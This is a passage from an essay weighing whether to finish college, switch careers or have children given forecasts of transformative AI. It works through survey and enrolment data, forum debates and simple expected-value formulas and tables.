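The last row is the strongest argument against leaving without a good offer. When friends asked Jurković whether they should drop out, he asked what they would do instead. He encouraged those who had a full-time role in AI safety and hesitated over those who planned to study alone and look for work. He thought college was a good place to wait, since a student can keep applying for jobs without a gap on their CV. The formula supports his advice. A student whose alternative is a poorly paid job gives up little by staying, so even a median of three years justifies finishing.

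Visas can be a stronger reason than pay to finish a degree. Jurković thinks he would probably have dropped out by his third year if he had not been an international student in the United States. Without a degree, he would have found it much harder to stay in the country and work on AI. Many employers also require a degree, however skilled the applicant is.

AI may raise or lower the degree premium, and it is hard to tell which. If AI can do the work that employers used to give new graduates, the premium shrinks. But AI also helps weak applicants do well on test tasks, so employers may rely more on degrees to tell candidates apart. Gallup (2026) found that Americans still consider a degree a worthwhile investment, and its senior partner Stephanie Marken said that graduates and employers confirm this. Their experience is mostly with degrees earned before AI could do much of a graduate's job,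 so it is weak evidence about the next ten years.

The formula also treats college only as a way to earn a higher salary. In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (2026), Krishnamurthi, a computing professor at Brown University, argues that AI tools work best for people who already know a great deal, because they have questions ready to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Krishnamurthi therefore advises students to leave college mentally "as close to middle-aged as possible", with the depth that comes from long practice, because those without it will fail when they use AI and won't notice. This is a good reason to study while people still have to check what AI produces. It is a weaker reason if AI soon checks its own work better than a graduate could, as many people with short timelines expect.

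The value of friendships is harder to estimate. Jurković's friends at Harvard were mostly students who shared his worries, and they kept one another working and helped one another find jobs. He counts the ten seconds he spent messaging a friend to apply to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, among the most useful of his life. A student with no such friends on campus might find them sooner at work.

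### Taking leave, or making the degree lighter

The 30-year-old's informed friend puts the chance of transformative AI by 2061 at only 60%. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the median arrival is about 26 years away, and finishing pays in every row of the table. A student with four years left who pays tuition and discounts future money would therefore reach opposite conclusions under the two sets of odds, and should look for a way to leave that is acceptable under both.

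A leave of absence is the obvious alternative to dropping out. On the basic assumptions, a student with two years left and the 30-year-old's odds has an 88% chance of graduating before AI arrives. If they take a job for a year and then return, they earn $40,000 now but delay by a year a salary worth about $53,000 after allowing for that chance. The leave costs them roughly $12,000, while leaving for good would cost about $190,000, or somewhat less after allowing for retirement. During the leave they find out whether the job suits them and whether the employer wants to keep them, and they can check the forecast again before deciding.

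A leave is not always available, and universities differ in how long they keep a place open. Scholarships may lapse, loan repayments may start, and a student whose visa depends on being enrolled may have to leave the country. Students benefit from getting the terms of return in writing before accepting a job. Returning also becomes less attractive as the student's friends graduate.

Jurković instead designed his own major through a Harvard programme for unusual subjects. He had ruled out computer science and statistics because both had time-consuming requirements that he thought would not help him work on AI safety. He estimates that this choice freed hundreds of hours for supervised research, part-time work and organising other students. His median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years when he started to 3 years in his final year, and has since risen to 5. He now thinks he went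 slightly too far in avoiding requirements, because his work sometimes needs more advanced statistics than he learned. This is a small problem compared with having no degree, and he could still learn the statistics from a textbook.

### Students who change subject because of jobs

Because of AI, far more students are changing what they study than are leaving college, and most of them seem worried about work. Park (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern is rising among young adults and centres on jobs. A 2025 poll by Harvard's Institute of Politics, cited by Fortune (2026), found that about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Students told Fortune that looking for an "AI-proof" subject was like shooting at a moving target.

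The largest recent survey of students' plans dates from October 2025, when Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, questioned 3,801 students. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reported that 42% of bachelor's students and 56% of students on shorter associate degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing subject because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reported that 70% of technology students had considered it. Only 16% of all students said they had switched for that reason, and some of them might have changed subject anyway. Gallup recruited the students from an online panel that people choose to join.

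A newer poll by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, which also asked about careers, found that 31% of students had changed their career plans because of AI, 24% had changed which jobs or companies they applied to, and 39% had considered switching subject (Stillman 2026, *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*). A changed career plan may mean anything from a new profession to a different first employer, so the 31% is probably a poor guide to how many students have made changes that would be hard to undo.

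Enrolment figures show what students did, which may differ from what they told pollsters. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, compares American enrolment this autumn with last autumn's.

| Level | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges, undergraduate | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year colleges, undergraduate | −12.3% | +4.3% |
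| Graduate programmes | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, noted that only about 46% of institutions, with nearly eight million students, had sent in data, and that the figures will probably change when the final count appears in January. They also noted that new limits on graduate student loans took effect this year, which may explain part of the fall in graduate computing enrollment. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the loan limits from that of any other cause.

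Some campuses have seen steeper falls. MarketWatch (2026) reported that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% to 555 in a year. That is still nearly twice the 2015 number, so part of the fall may be the end of a boom.

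The Associated Press put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1% and found that philosophy and art history graduates were more likely to have jobs (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). It attributed the high unemployment partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the decline. Jack Zemke sent out hundreds of applications before graduating from Tulane University and got few replies, then found work at a civil engineering firm that wanted someone to promote AI.

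Very little of this seems to come from fear of extinction, which would give students no reason to choose nursing over programming. If many students expected to die by 2030, total enrolment would presumably be falling. But ten students leaving in Boston wouldn't noticeably change figures covering eight million, so the figures can't show whether departures like Blair's have become more common.

Changing subject can add a year of study. On the 30-year-old's odds, transformative AI has about a 6% chance of arriving during that year, so the new field has to pay about 7% more than the old one to make up for the delay. If the median arrival date is five years away, it has to pay about 15% more. A student who expects AI to take over programming first and nursing much later could easily find a pay gap that large. One who expects AI to take over both at about the same time would do better to finish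 the degree they have started.

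## Whether to change career, and how fast

Someone ten years into a profession usually has more to lose by changing careers than a student does, including a salary that may support a family. Some people who change careers because of AI want to reduce the danger, some want to earn as much as they can while human work still pays, and others want to do work they love before it is too late. Someone worried about wages may therefore want to work at an AI company because it pays best, while someone worried about extinction may want to avoid working there.

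### Why people leave, or stay

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the AI companies were endangering everyone. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned OpenAI shares. In his resignation post, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race to start skipping steps in overseeing its models.

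A day or two before resigning, Coxon contacted Soares, who advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said later, in the interview that Gioino reported. The advice was sensible when he gave it. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and someone who stays can help with another letter. Other researchers had resigned with public warnings and drawn far less attention. Coxon's post spread so widely partly because, as Axios noted, Hubinger publicly backed it while still working at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also confirmed some of Coxon's claims. Some of the resignation's effect therefore came from people who shared his fears and kept their jobs, and the next person to resign can't count on the same response.

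TJF.lol's *On Quitting Meta and a Startup* gives a more typical account of the second motive. After five years and two promotions, an engineer left Meta in June 2025 for an AI start-up, giving up a lot of money, because AI was changing software engineering and "I didn't want to get left behind". The engineer quit the start-up six months later. An essay quoted in *AI's permanent underclass problem* describes tech workers "scrambling for lucrative A.I. jobs" to secure financial freedom, even when they have ethical doubts about the work.

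The third motive can be a reason to stay put. In a forum discussion called *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, a university teacher saw a high risk that AI or something else would soon threaten humanity, but would "carry on like I always do". The teacher loved the job, spent time with family and felt there was nothing left to do before dying. Chad Whitacre, however, announced in a May 2026 letter, which Willison (2026) shared in *I Am Retiring from Tech to Live Offline*, that he was giving up tech and that AI was "the last straw". He wanted to preserve a way of life and was not predicting catastrophe. Enjoyable work is rewarding from the first day, so this motive depends less than the other two on when transformative AI or catastrophe arrives, but anyone who takes a pay cut for it will have less saved if they live to be old.

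### Earning while human work still pays

An office worker who fears for their wages might consider retraining in a trade that AI can't yet do. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that a student who could become a consultant should not become a plumber instead. The pay gap is so large that it may take a long time to close, even if consultants' wages fall and plumbers' wages rise. He thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be, but mainly for people who were already undecided between a trade and college.

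Todd also expects partial automation to raise many wages before full automation lowers them. AI reads medical images well, but American radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images. There are more radiologists than before, and they earn around $500,000 on average. Cash machines halved the staff that each bank branch needed, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years until customers started banking on their phones. He therefore suggests that people look for the parts of their field that are hard for AI, such as managing people or making messy practical judgements, and be ready to move again.

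This advice is good if the rising phase lasts for years. Tellers had two decades, but someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is ten years away can't assume as much. If the rising phase is short, it makes more sense to save more of the high wage while it lasts than to spend two of those years learning plumbing.

### The argument for urgency

People who want to reduce the danger often feel they must start at once. They believe that little time is left to affect the outcome, that their own work could affect it, and that too few others are doing that work.

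The evidence that the critical period will be short is fairly strong. *Policy career planning*, a blog post from August 2026, treats the next one to four years as critical and puts the chance that AI could fully automate its own research within a year at about 10%. Todd heard a similar figure in February from forecasters he trusts, and Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Clark's figure leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer, and people may still be making important decisions for years afterwards. The blogger compares what is coming to March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID. Some of the people who mattered most then had spent years writing pandemic plans, and others were well placed and acted quickly, so the comparison supports preparing as well as hurrying.

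One person's influence is usually tiny. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 15%. On average, each of them lowers it by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. That is too little to justify much sacrifice by someone who only wants to live longer. Across eight billion people, though, it amounts to 80,000 expected lives saved, which can be a very strong argument for someone who cares about strangers. Todd also mentions a more modest personal benefit, feeling less stressed when he is doing his part.

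Some people's influence may even be harmful. A safety researcher at an AI company may make its models easier to sell, or help the company stay in a race that would be slower without it. Anthropic's staff think no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so it is better that they build transformative AI first. Coxon rejected this argument. Safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes models more powerful, because OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. Someone considering such a job could ask whether the work would still be worth doing if the company used it only to release its next model sooner.

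### Crowded openings and empty posts

So many people apply for AI safety roles that it is hard to maintain that few others will do the work. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) counted 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 round of its research fellowship, of whom 126 (5.7%) got an offer. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on interviews with 18 people trying to enter the field and 7 on the hiring side, mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for one post. It also mentions a hiring manager who routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed qualified to go straight to the next stage. Whoever takes such a job adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's, which may be small.

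Yet according to the same interviews, posts stay empty for months. Some organisations would rather leave a post unfilled than hire the wrong person, and some applicants who looked impressive on paper did badly in trials. Todd said METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for only one or two a quarter. A newcomer with the skills those organisations lack would therefore add a lot, while another promising generalist might add almost nothing.

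*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs* (2026) gives some idea of what employers want, based on the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026, about 100 a month. Employers asked for research skills in 43% of the advertisements, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and legal skills in only 1.2%. They asked for information security in 19% overall but in 49% of those from AI companies. They wanted management experience for just over half of leadership posts and research for 9%. The figures exclude jobs not listed by 80,000 Hours and don't show how many people applied for each kind. An earlier analysis, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, found that 80,000 Hours' AI-related listings rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024.

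Poor fit is a real risk, but a rejection is weak evidence of it. MATS (2026) estimated that, across several rounds of its fellowship, applications explain at most about a quarter of the differences in how mentors later rated the fellows. A coding test that predicted who got in did not predict those ratings. Mentors rated only the people admitted, though, so the test may still have screened out weak candidates. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes winning a place for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on the CV.

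Experienced people have found it hard to move into AI safety. Thirteen of those interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, with 15 years of experience on average, called it the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes a faster move, by an engineer who had expected to need years and found a job in three months after accepting some trade-offs. That was in 2023, before the field became as crowded as it is now. People who try, fail and return to their old profession have little reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make switching look easier than it is.

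### Starting now or training first

Suppose three years of training would triple what someone achieves each year, and they achieve nothing while training. If they have exactly T years left to make a difference, starting now yields T years' worth of work at their current rate, and training first yields 3(T − 3) years' worth. Training first is better only if they have more than 4.5 years left.

Nobody knows T, however. Suppose instead that the period could end at any time, at a constant rate h. Someone who starts now expects to achieve 1/h. Someone who trains has a chance of e^(−3h) of finishing in time, and from then on expects to achieve 3/h. Training is better if

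3e^(−3h) > 1

which means that h has to be below about 0.37, or 37% a year. (That is a continuous rate, equivalent to a 31% chance of the period ending in any one year.) At 37% the average wait is only 2.7 years, which is less time than the training takes.

This is true even though the trainee will probably never get to use the training. At the break-even rate, there is a two-thirds chance that the period ends before they finish. In the other third of cases, it lasts another 2.7 years on average, during which they achieve three times as much. Almost nine tenths of the trainee's expected achievement comes from the one-in-five chance that the period lasts longer than 4.5 years. Planning around a single date leaves out that possibility.

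More generally, n years of training are worthwhile if they multiply yearly output by more than 2^(n/m), where m is the median number of years left. The table shows how much training has to increase output.

| Median time left | 1 year of training | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 183% | 700% |
| 5 years | 15% | 52% | 130% |
| 10.5 years (the 30-year-old) | 7% | 22% | 49% |
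| 26 years (the informed friend) | 3% | 8% | 17% |

*Policy career planning* says that a six-year PhD "seems insane" for someone who takes superintelligence seriously. With a median timeline of about four years, the PhD would have to nearly triple the person's output to be worthwhile, so the remark is harsh but fair on those odds. The 30-year-old's output would have to rise by only about half.

The formula treats a year's work as equally valuable whenever it happens, but early work may count for more because fewer people are doing it. If the value of a year's work falls at a steady rate, that rate is added to h. On the 30-year-old's odds, taking three years to triple output is still worthwhile unless the value falls by more than about 30% a year. A six-year PhD that only doubles output stops being worthwhile if the value falls by about 5% a year, which is quite plausible given the growing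 number of applicants.

Some work gains value with time, however. Ord's examples in *Broad timelines* include founding a research field or an organisation. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. Few founders do as well, but someone who expects only three more years would be unlikely to start such a project at all.

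People with experience of PhDs disagree about their value. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit an AI safety PhD in Germany, points out that a PhD takes three to seven years, that employers in the field care more about good work than degrees, and that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. But it also says that a great mentor outweighs most other considerations. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at producing research leads, the people who decide what a team should study, but accepts that most other jobs don't need a PhD.

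80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* divides people in much the same way. It encourages strong software engineers to apply for research jobs now, even without a background in machine learning, and describes a PhD from a top-ten department as a route to leading research. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* emphasizes personal fit, and the table supports this for the 30-year-old. Whether a PhD raises someone's output by 20% or by 200% depends on the person and the supervisor, and that difference matters more than moving the median by a few years. But with a median of two years, hardly any PhD would be worthwhile, however good the fit.

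### What a hedged switch looks like

When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in 2025, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might fail. Its current guidance for individuals, as Todd explained it to Qureshi, is more cautious. He describes three futures, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says that not everyone should bet on the earliest. A senior official who already has influence has more reason to act now than a new graduate.

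In another interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord considers it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret when another would do more good. He has a point about which problem to work on, because other people can prepare for the futures that one worker ignores. But that worker still has to pay their own rent, so it makes sense to take more risk in choosing a problem than with money.

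A hiring process can take eight months. The 30-year-old spends $60,000 a year and would need $40,000 to cover eight months without a salary, so applying while still employed is safer. Most of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent hundreds of hours preparing, some of them while working full-time. Todd suggests starting with a short course and a piece of work to show employers, and asking people at the organisations what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate.

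A fellowship is a cheap way to test the new career if an employer will grant leave. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks at $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. On a salary of $84,000, the 30-year-old would lose about $16,000 in pay and receive about $11,500, and the free housing and meals could make up much of the difference. People who can't get leave can give money to organisations they trust, which Todd recommends to those who keep their jobs.

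The choice of skill matters because the 30-year-old sees a 52% chance that the world will still be ordinary in ten years. Information security is a strong option because AI companies, banks and hospitals all want it. Management and operations experience transfers almost as well. Someone who spends five years becoming an expert in a debate that only a few dozen people follow will find it harder to return to ordinary work.

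Someone who already reviews their odds once a year can decide then whether to continue with the switch, and should write down in advance what would count as failure. *Policy career planning* recommends rethinking every few months, which suits someone choosing between projects but is too often for someone whose applications take eight months. Because selection is so noisy, one rejection should not count as failure. The 30-year-old might decide to return to their old field if a year and fifteen applications bring no offer, and should look for a job there before their savings run out.

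## Whether and when to have children

People can't undo having a child or waiting too long to have one, whereas they can usually reverse a career change made because of AI.

Members of LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued for years about whether to have children before transformative AI arrives, and people with similar fears have made different choices. One person who had worked for four years at the nonprofit that Soares now leads announced that they were expecting a child. Jurković, the Harvard student who designed his own major, wrote in his newsletter's subtitle that AGI would keep him from raising a family. He put his chance of raising children to adulthood at about 15%.

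A forum member who works in AI told him that he should have said he didn't *want* to raise a family, because she thought he had a more than 90% chance of managing it. They disagreed mostly about the forecast. She gave superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, while he gave it about 85% within their lifetimes. They also meant different things by raising a family. He meant looking after a child from birth to 18, and agreed that AI probably wouldn't stop him from having a one-year-old.

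### The odds that a child grows up

The 30-year-old estimates a 22.5% chance of catastrophe before retiring in 2061. A child born next year would turn 18 in 2045, so by that estimate the chance of catastrophe during childhood is at most 22.5%. Over 18 years the same odds give about 17%. The table compares this with other people's odds, including the figure from Hubinger that Axios reported. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that a catastrophe would kill the child and that the yearly risks hold for 18 years, neither of which Hubinger or Soares has claimed.

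| Whose odds | Chance that AI kills a newborn before 18 | Years of childhood the newborn can expect, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The informed friend | 2% | 17.8 |
| The 30-year-old | 17% | 16.1 |
| Hubinger ("over 10%" in a decade) | At least 17% | At most 16.4 |
| Soares ("more than 50%" in a decade) | At least 71% | At most 10.3 |

Some forum members reply that parents have always faced bad odds. *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) pooled records from hunter-gatherers and historical populations, in which around 27% of newborns died in their first year and nearly half died before adulthood. By that standard, 17% is a low risk. United Nations estimates suggest that more than one child in ten still dies before the age of five in Niger and Nigeria.

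The comparison is only partly fair. Most parents in the past had no reliable contraception and needed grown children to support them in old age, so the size of their families doesn't show that they found the odds acceptable. They could also expect some children to survive. If each of six children has a 46% risk of dying, independently of the others, the chance of losing all six is about 1%. Having more children gives no such protection against an AI catastrophe, which would kill all of them or none. More than half of the historical deaths came in the first year, whereas a catastrophe might come when a child is old enough to be frightened.

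The historical record of child mortality is good evidence that a life with a high risk of ending early can be worth starting, since few people would say that the half of everyone ever born who died young should never have been born. It is much weaker evidence of how much risk a couple should accept when they have a choice.

### Is it fair to the child?

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, a mother who writes about effective altruism, argues that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than never being born. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time by about age one, so another five, ten or twenty years would be very worthwhile for her own children. When she and her husband asked their older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

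She admits that the data on children's happiness are poor. She relies partly on the finding that happiness follows a U-shaped curve over a lifetime, with childhood at one of the high ends, but a reader pointed out that other researchers dispute the curve. Her own children's answers are weak evidence too, because few children would tell their parents that they don't enjoy life. But her argument depends on little more than the claim that most children enjoy life, which is fairly obvious without a survey.

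A LessWrong member who opposes having children at all argued that although any child may die of cancer at ten, nobody sets out to have a child they *know* will. This member thought a child who learned that their parents had never expected them to drive a car or have a first kiss would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Another member answered that they would still want to have been born even if their parents had known they would die at ten. Someone else noted that a child with cancer dies long before their friends, whereas extinction would kill the child and their friends together.

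The reply also depends on the odds. Parents who share Soares's forecast would be having a child they expect to lose, while those who share the 30-year-old's would expect the child to grow up but accept a serious risk that it won't.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explains why it is hard to say that a child born when catastrophe is near has been wronged. A child conceived ten years later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. Waiting until the danger has passed therefore wouldn't give the first child a longer life, because that child would never exist. Unless the first child's life is worse than nothing, being born hasn't made the child worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He still thought the choice mattered, because it seems worse to have the child with the shorter life when the couple could as easily have had the other.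 That is an argument for waiting, if waiting is easy.

Some philosophers reject Wise's starting point. David Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), argues that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who is never born avoids pain and is deprived of nothing, so on this view it is always better not to be born. If Benatar is right, people shouldn't have had children in 1950 either, and a forecast about AI adds little to the case against having them. One of Wise's readers took much the same position, on the grounds that every child eventually dies. Another replied that parents can't ask a child's consent to being born, or to much else, and can only apologise if they chose badly.

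A weaker and more popular view, usually traced to the philosopher Jan Narveson, is that nobody has a duty to create a happy life, but the prospect of a miserable one is a reason not to create it. On this view, the kind of catastrophe matters a great deal. Wise argues that a good life cut short by a painless death is still worth having. A life with decades of suffering under hostile AI, or in a world at war, could be worse than never being born. Wise says her case assumes death is the worst outcome. She finds worse outcomes very difficult to think about, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more than she has.

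Whether being born would be good for the child depends heavily on how likely severe suffering is and how bad it would be. If a good life counts as 1, a life of severe suffering counts as −10, and those are the only two possibilities, being born is good for the child on average as long as the chance of suffering is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If severe suffering counts as −100, the chance has to be below about 1%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance or of how much such suffering should count. People in forum debates often assume that an AI able to kill everyone would do it quickly, which would make such suffering unlikely. But Christiano and Kokotajlo both describe futures in which humans lose control and many survive, and neither says much about what daily life would be like.

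A future without paid work is a lesser worry. One LessWrong member compared the fear that AI will leave a child unable to do intellectual work with the risk every parent takes of having a child with an intellectual disability. By that comparison, people who would love a child with such a disability need not let the fear about work stop them from having children.

### What it costs the parents' other aims

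Kokotajlo explained on LessWrong why he had no second child. His estimate of the chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and his timeline had shortened again since. He thought the decision to have a child depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the danger and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work. He thought it would in his case.

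Mowshowitz told his readers that few people can use this argument, but the arithmetic supports him less than it first seems to. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 safety workers saved 80,000 expected lives. If a child took up a tenth of one worker's effort, that worker would save 8,000 fewer expected lives, a far greater loss than any private reason could justify to someone who counted every life equally. But the same reasoning would also rule out taking weekends off, and Salamon's point about long emergencies applies to both children and weekends. The example's ten-point cut in risk is also a guess, and many workers would be easy to replace. Kokotajlo has a better claim than most to be hard to replace, because other forecasters and journalists follow his estimates closely.

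Wise accepts both people who feel entitled to make large personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, and people who care more about the work than about fulfilment at home. She calls it corrosive for a community to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. She doesn't believe theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. Her compromise is to spend heavily on childcare, which she thinks is still better for the children than not existing. This is easier with a high income, and one forum member said he would strongly consider a family if he had a million dollars.

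Parents also give up sleep, money and free time, mostly in the early years, while many of the rewards come later. Several forum members saw this as the best selfish reason to hold back, because a couple might go through the hard years and die before the better ones. The formula used for degrees can test this argument. Suppose each of the first three years lowers the parents' happiness by as much as each later year raises it. With a constant hazard of catastrophe, having the child is still worth it for them if the chance of getting through those three years is above one half, which means a median time to catastrophe of more than three years. If the early years are twice as bad as the later ones are good, the median has to be more than about five years, and if they are three times as bad, more than about seven.

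Even with Soares's odds, which have a median of just under ten years, the formula gives the parents a net benefit in all three cases. Some parents would say it is too pessimistic about having a baby. One mother had assumed a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years of the birth. A month after her first was born, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world had ended the next day, and she was expecting her second when she wrote about it.

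The formula leaves out fear, which may be the larger burden. People without children said they would dread being unable to protect a child from AI, as well as their own deaths. A forum member whose first child was three months old felt an unexpected weight from wanting to give her a good world and knowing that no parent can ensure one.

### Waiting until after AI

One EA Forum member plans to have children only after AGI arrives, to see its effects first. They expect to decide in their thirties, semi-retired, with machines doing most work. The advantages of waiting are that the parents would have more time and would know whether the transition had gone well, and medicine might have improved. Waiting also answers Parfit's worry, since a child born after the danger would have better prospects than one born before it.

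Fertility declines with age, however, so waiting to see how AI develops can reduce the chance of having a child. Leridon's *Can assisted reproduction technology compensate for the natural decline in fertility with age?* (2004) estimated how many women conceive a child they carry to birth within four years of starting to try. Without treatment, 91% of those who start at 30 do, compared with 84% at 35 and 64% at 40. Interpolating between these figures gives about 87% at 33 and 72% at 38. In Leridon's model, treatment such as IVF made up for half of the births lost by waiting from 30 to 35, and for less than 30% of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40.

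If a couple aged 33 have the same odds as the 30-year-old and wait five years, there is a 28% chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. They would probably turn 38 without learning what they had waited to find out.

| | Start trying at 33 | Wait until 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has arrived and they survived it | – | 21% |
| AI has not arrived | – | 72% |
| Catastrophe has already happened | – | 7% |
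| Chance of a child within four years of trying | 87% | 72% |
| Overall chance of having a child | 87% | 67% |

Waiting five years lowers the couple's chance of having a child by 20 percentage points, but it also avoids a risk of about 6% of having a child who dies before the age of five. Even if AI brought medicine that could help every couple conceive, their overall chance of having a child after waiting would be only 73%, because the medicine would probably not exist yet when they turned 38. If they waited for AI instead of for five years, they would have a 50% chance of still waiting at 43.

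Waiting lowers the chances more for couples who want more than one child. *Realizing a desired family size* (Habbema et al., 2015) estimates that, without IVF, a couple has at least a 75% chance of having two children if the woman starts trying by 34, and about a 50% chance if she starts at 38. A woman who starts at 32 still has a 90% chance of having one child, so someone in their mid-twenties who wants only one can wait several years with little effect on their chances.

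Freezing eggs makes waiting somewhat safer, though it costs thousands of dollars and doesn't guarantee a child. *Predicting the likelihood of live birth for elective oocyte cryopreservation* (Goldman et al., 2017) estimated that a woman needs about 10 frozen eggs at 34, or 20 at 37, for a 75% chance of at least one birth. Couples who plan to wait would get the most protection by freezing eggs early, when they feel the least need to.

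Earlier fears show how long waiting can last. In 2012, one LessWrong member advised people not to create new lives until humanity had a better idea of what it could hope for. Anyone who took that advice at 33 is now 47. Wise mentions a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes. A couple aged 33 at the end of 1983 who waited for that fear to ease would have been about 39 when polls showed it had clearly fallen, and might still have been able to have a child.

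### What a couple might regret

The couple can't hedge this decision as they would with a pension, because they either have a child or they don't. They can instead consider how each choice would look in each future. The odds below are the 30-year-old's estimates for the year when a child born next year would turn 18.

| Outcome | Odds | They had a child | They wanted one and held back |
|---|---|---|---|
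| Ordinary world | 31% | The usual rewards and worries of parents | A lasting loss, caused by a forecast that was wrong or early |
| Survival in a changed world | 52% | A child who may never earn a living and may need their savings | A lasting loss, unless medicine lets them choose again |
| Catastrophe | 17% | Some years together, then fear for the child | Less to fear, but no years as parents |

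Holding back from having a child looks worse in the first two rows, which together have 83% of the probability. In the third, it spares the couple a terrible fear, but they miss the years they would have had with the child. Their answer should therefore depend more on how much they want a child than on whether catastrophe has a 17% or a 2% chance. Having one is also acceptable on the informed friend's odds, so it passes that test. On Soares's odds, the third row would have a 71% probability, and the couple would have to decide whether perhaps ten years as parents would be worth the fear.

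One forum member called having children basically a free bet, because children are wonderful if AI goes well, and if it kills everyone, it makes no difference whether a couple had them. Others objected that it makes a difference to the child who dies and to parents who spend years expecting it. The objection is right, but the usual forum advice to have a child if you would have wanted one without AI still holds. The free-bet argument gives no reason to have a child to anyone who doesn't want one. The case for having children so that they can help solve the problem is also weak, since someone who wanted to influence the future through other people could do so sooner by teaching interested students.

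### Are people having fewer children because of AI?

Molly Kinder, the mother in the CNN story of September 2026, is a former Brookings researcher who founded an organisation on AI and jobs. She told Shammas that despite her expertise, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." Her three children were already born, as was the son of Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia who also appears in the story. Haber Aktüel's *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (2026), a Turkish retelling, reports that Black thought for a long time about climate change before having him three and a half years ago. She hadn't considered superintelligent computers then, but now the fear is constantly on her mind. Other mothers have asked on online forums what it meant to bring children into this world. The story is good evidence that parents are worried, but it doesn't provide any that couples are having fewer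 children.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks people whether AI is a reason to have fewer children, though Haber Aktüel cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. Surveys on family size mostly point to money. The Independent reported that finances were the top reason for limiting family size in Brigham Young University's 2025 American Family Survey of 3,000 people, the first time in the survey's 11 years that they ranked first. Respondents named money twice as often as any other reason. In an April 2026 Harris Poll, half or more of the adults under 46 who didn't want children, didn't want more or weren't sure felt pressure to choose between children and financial security, according to the Miami Herald. Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, commissioned the poll, which covered only 629 people.

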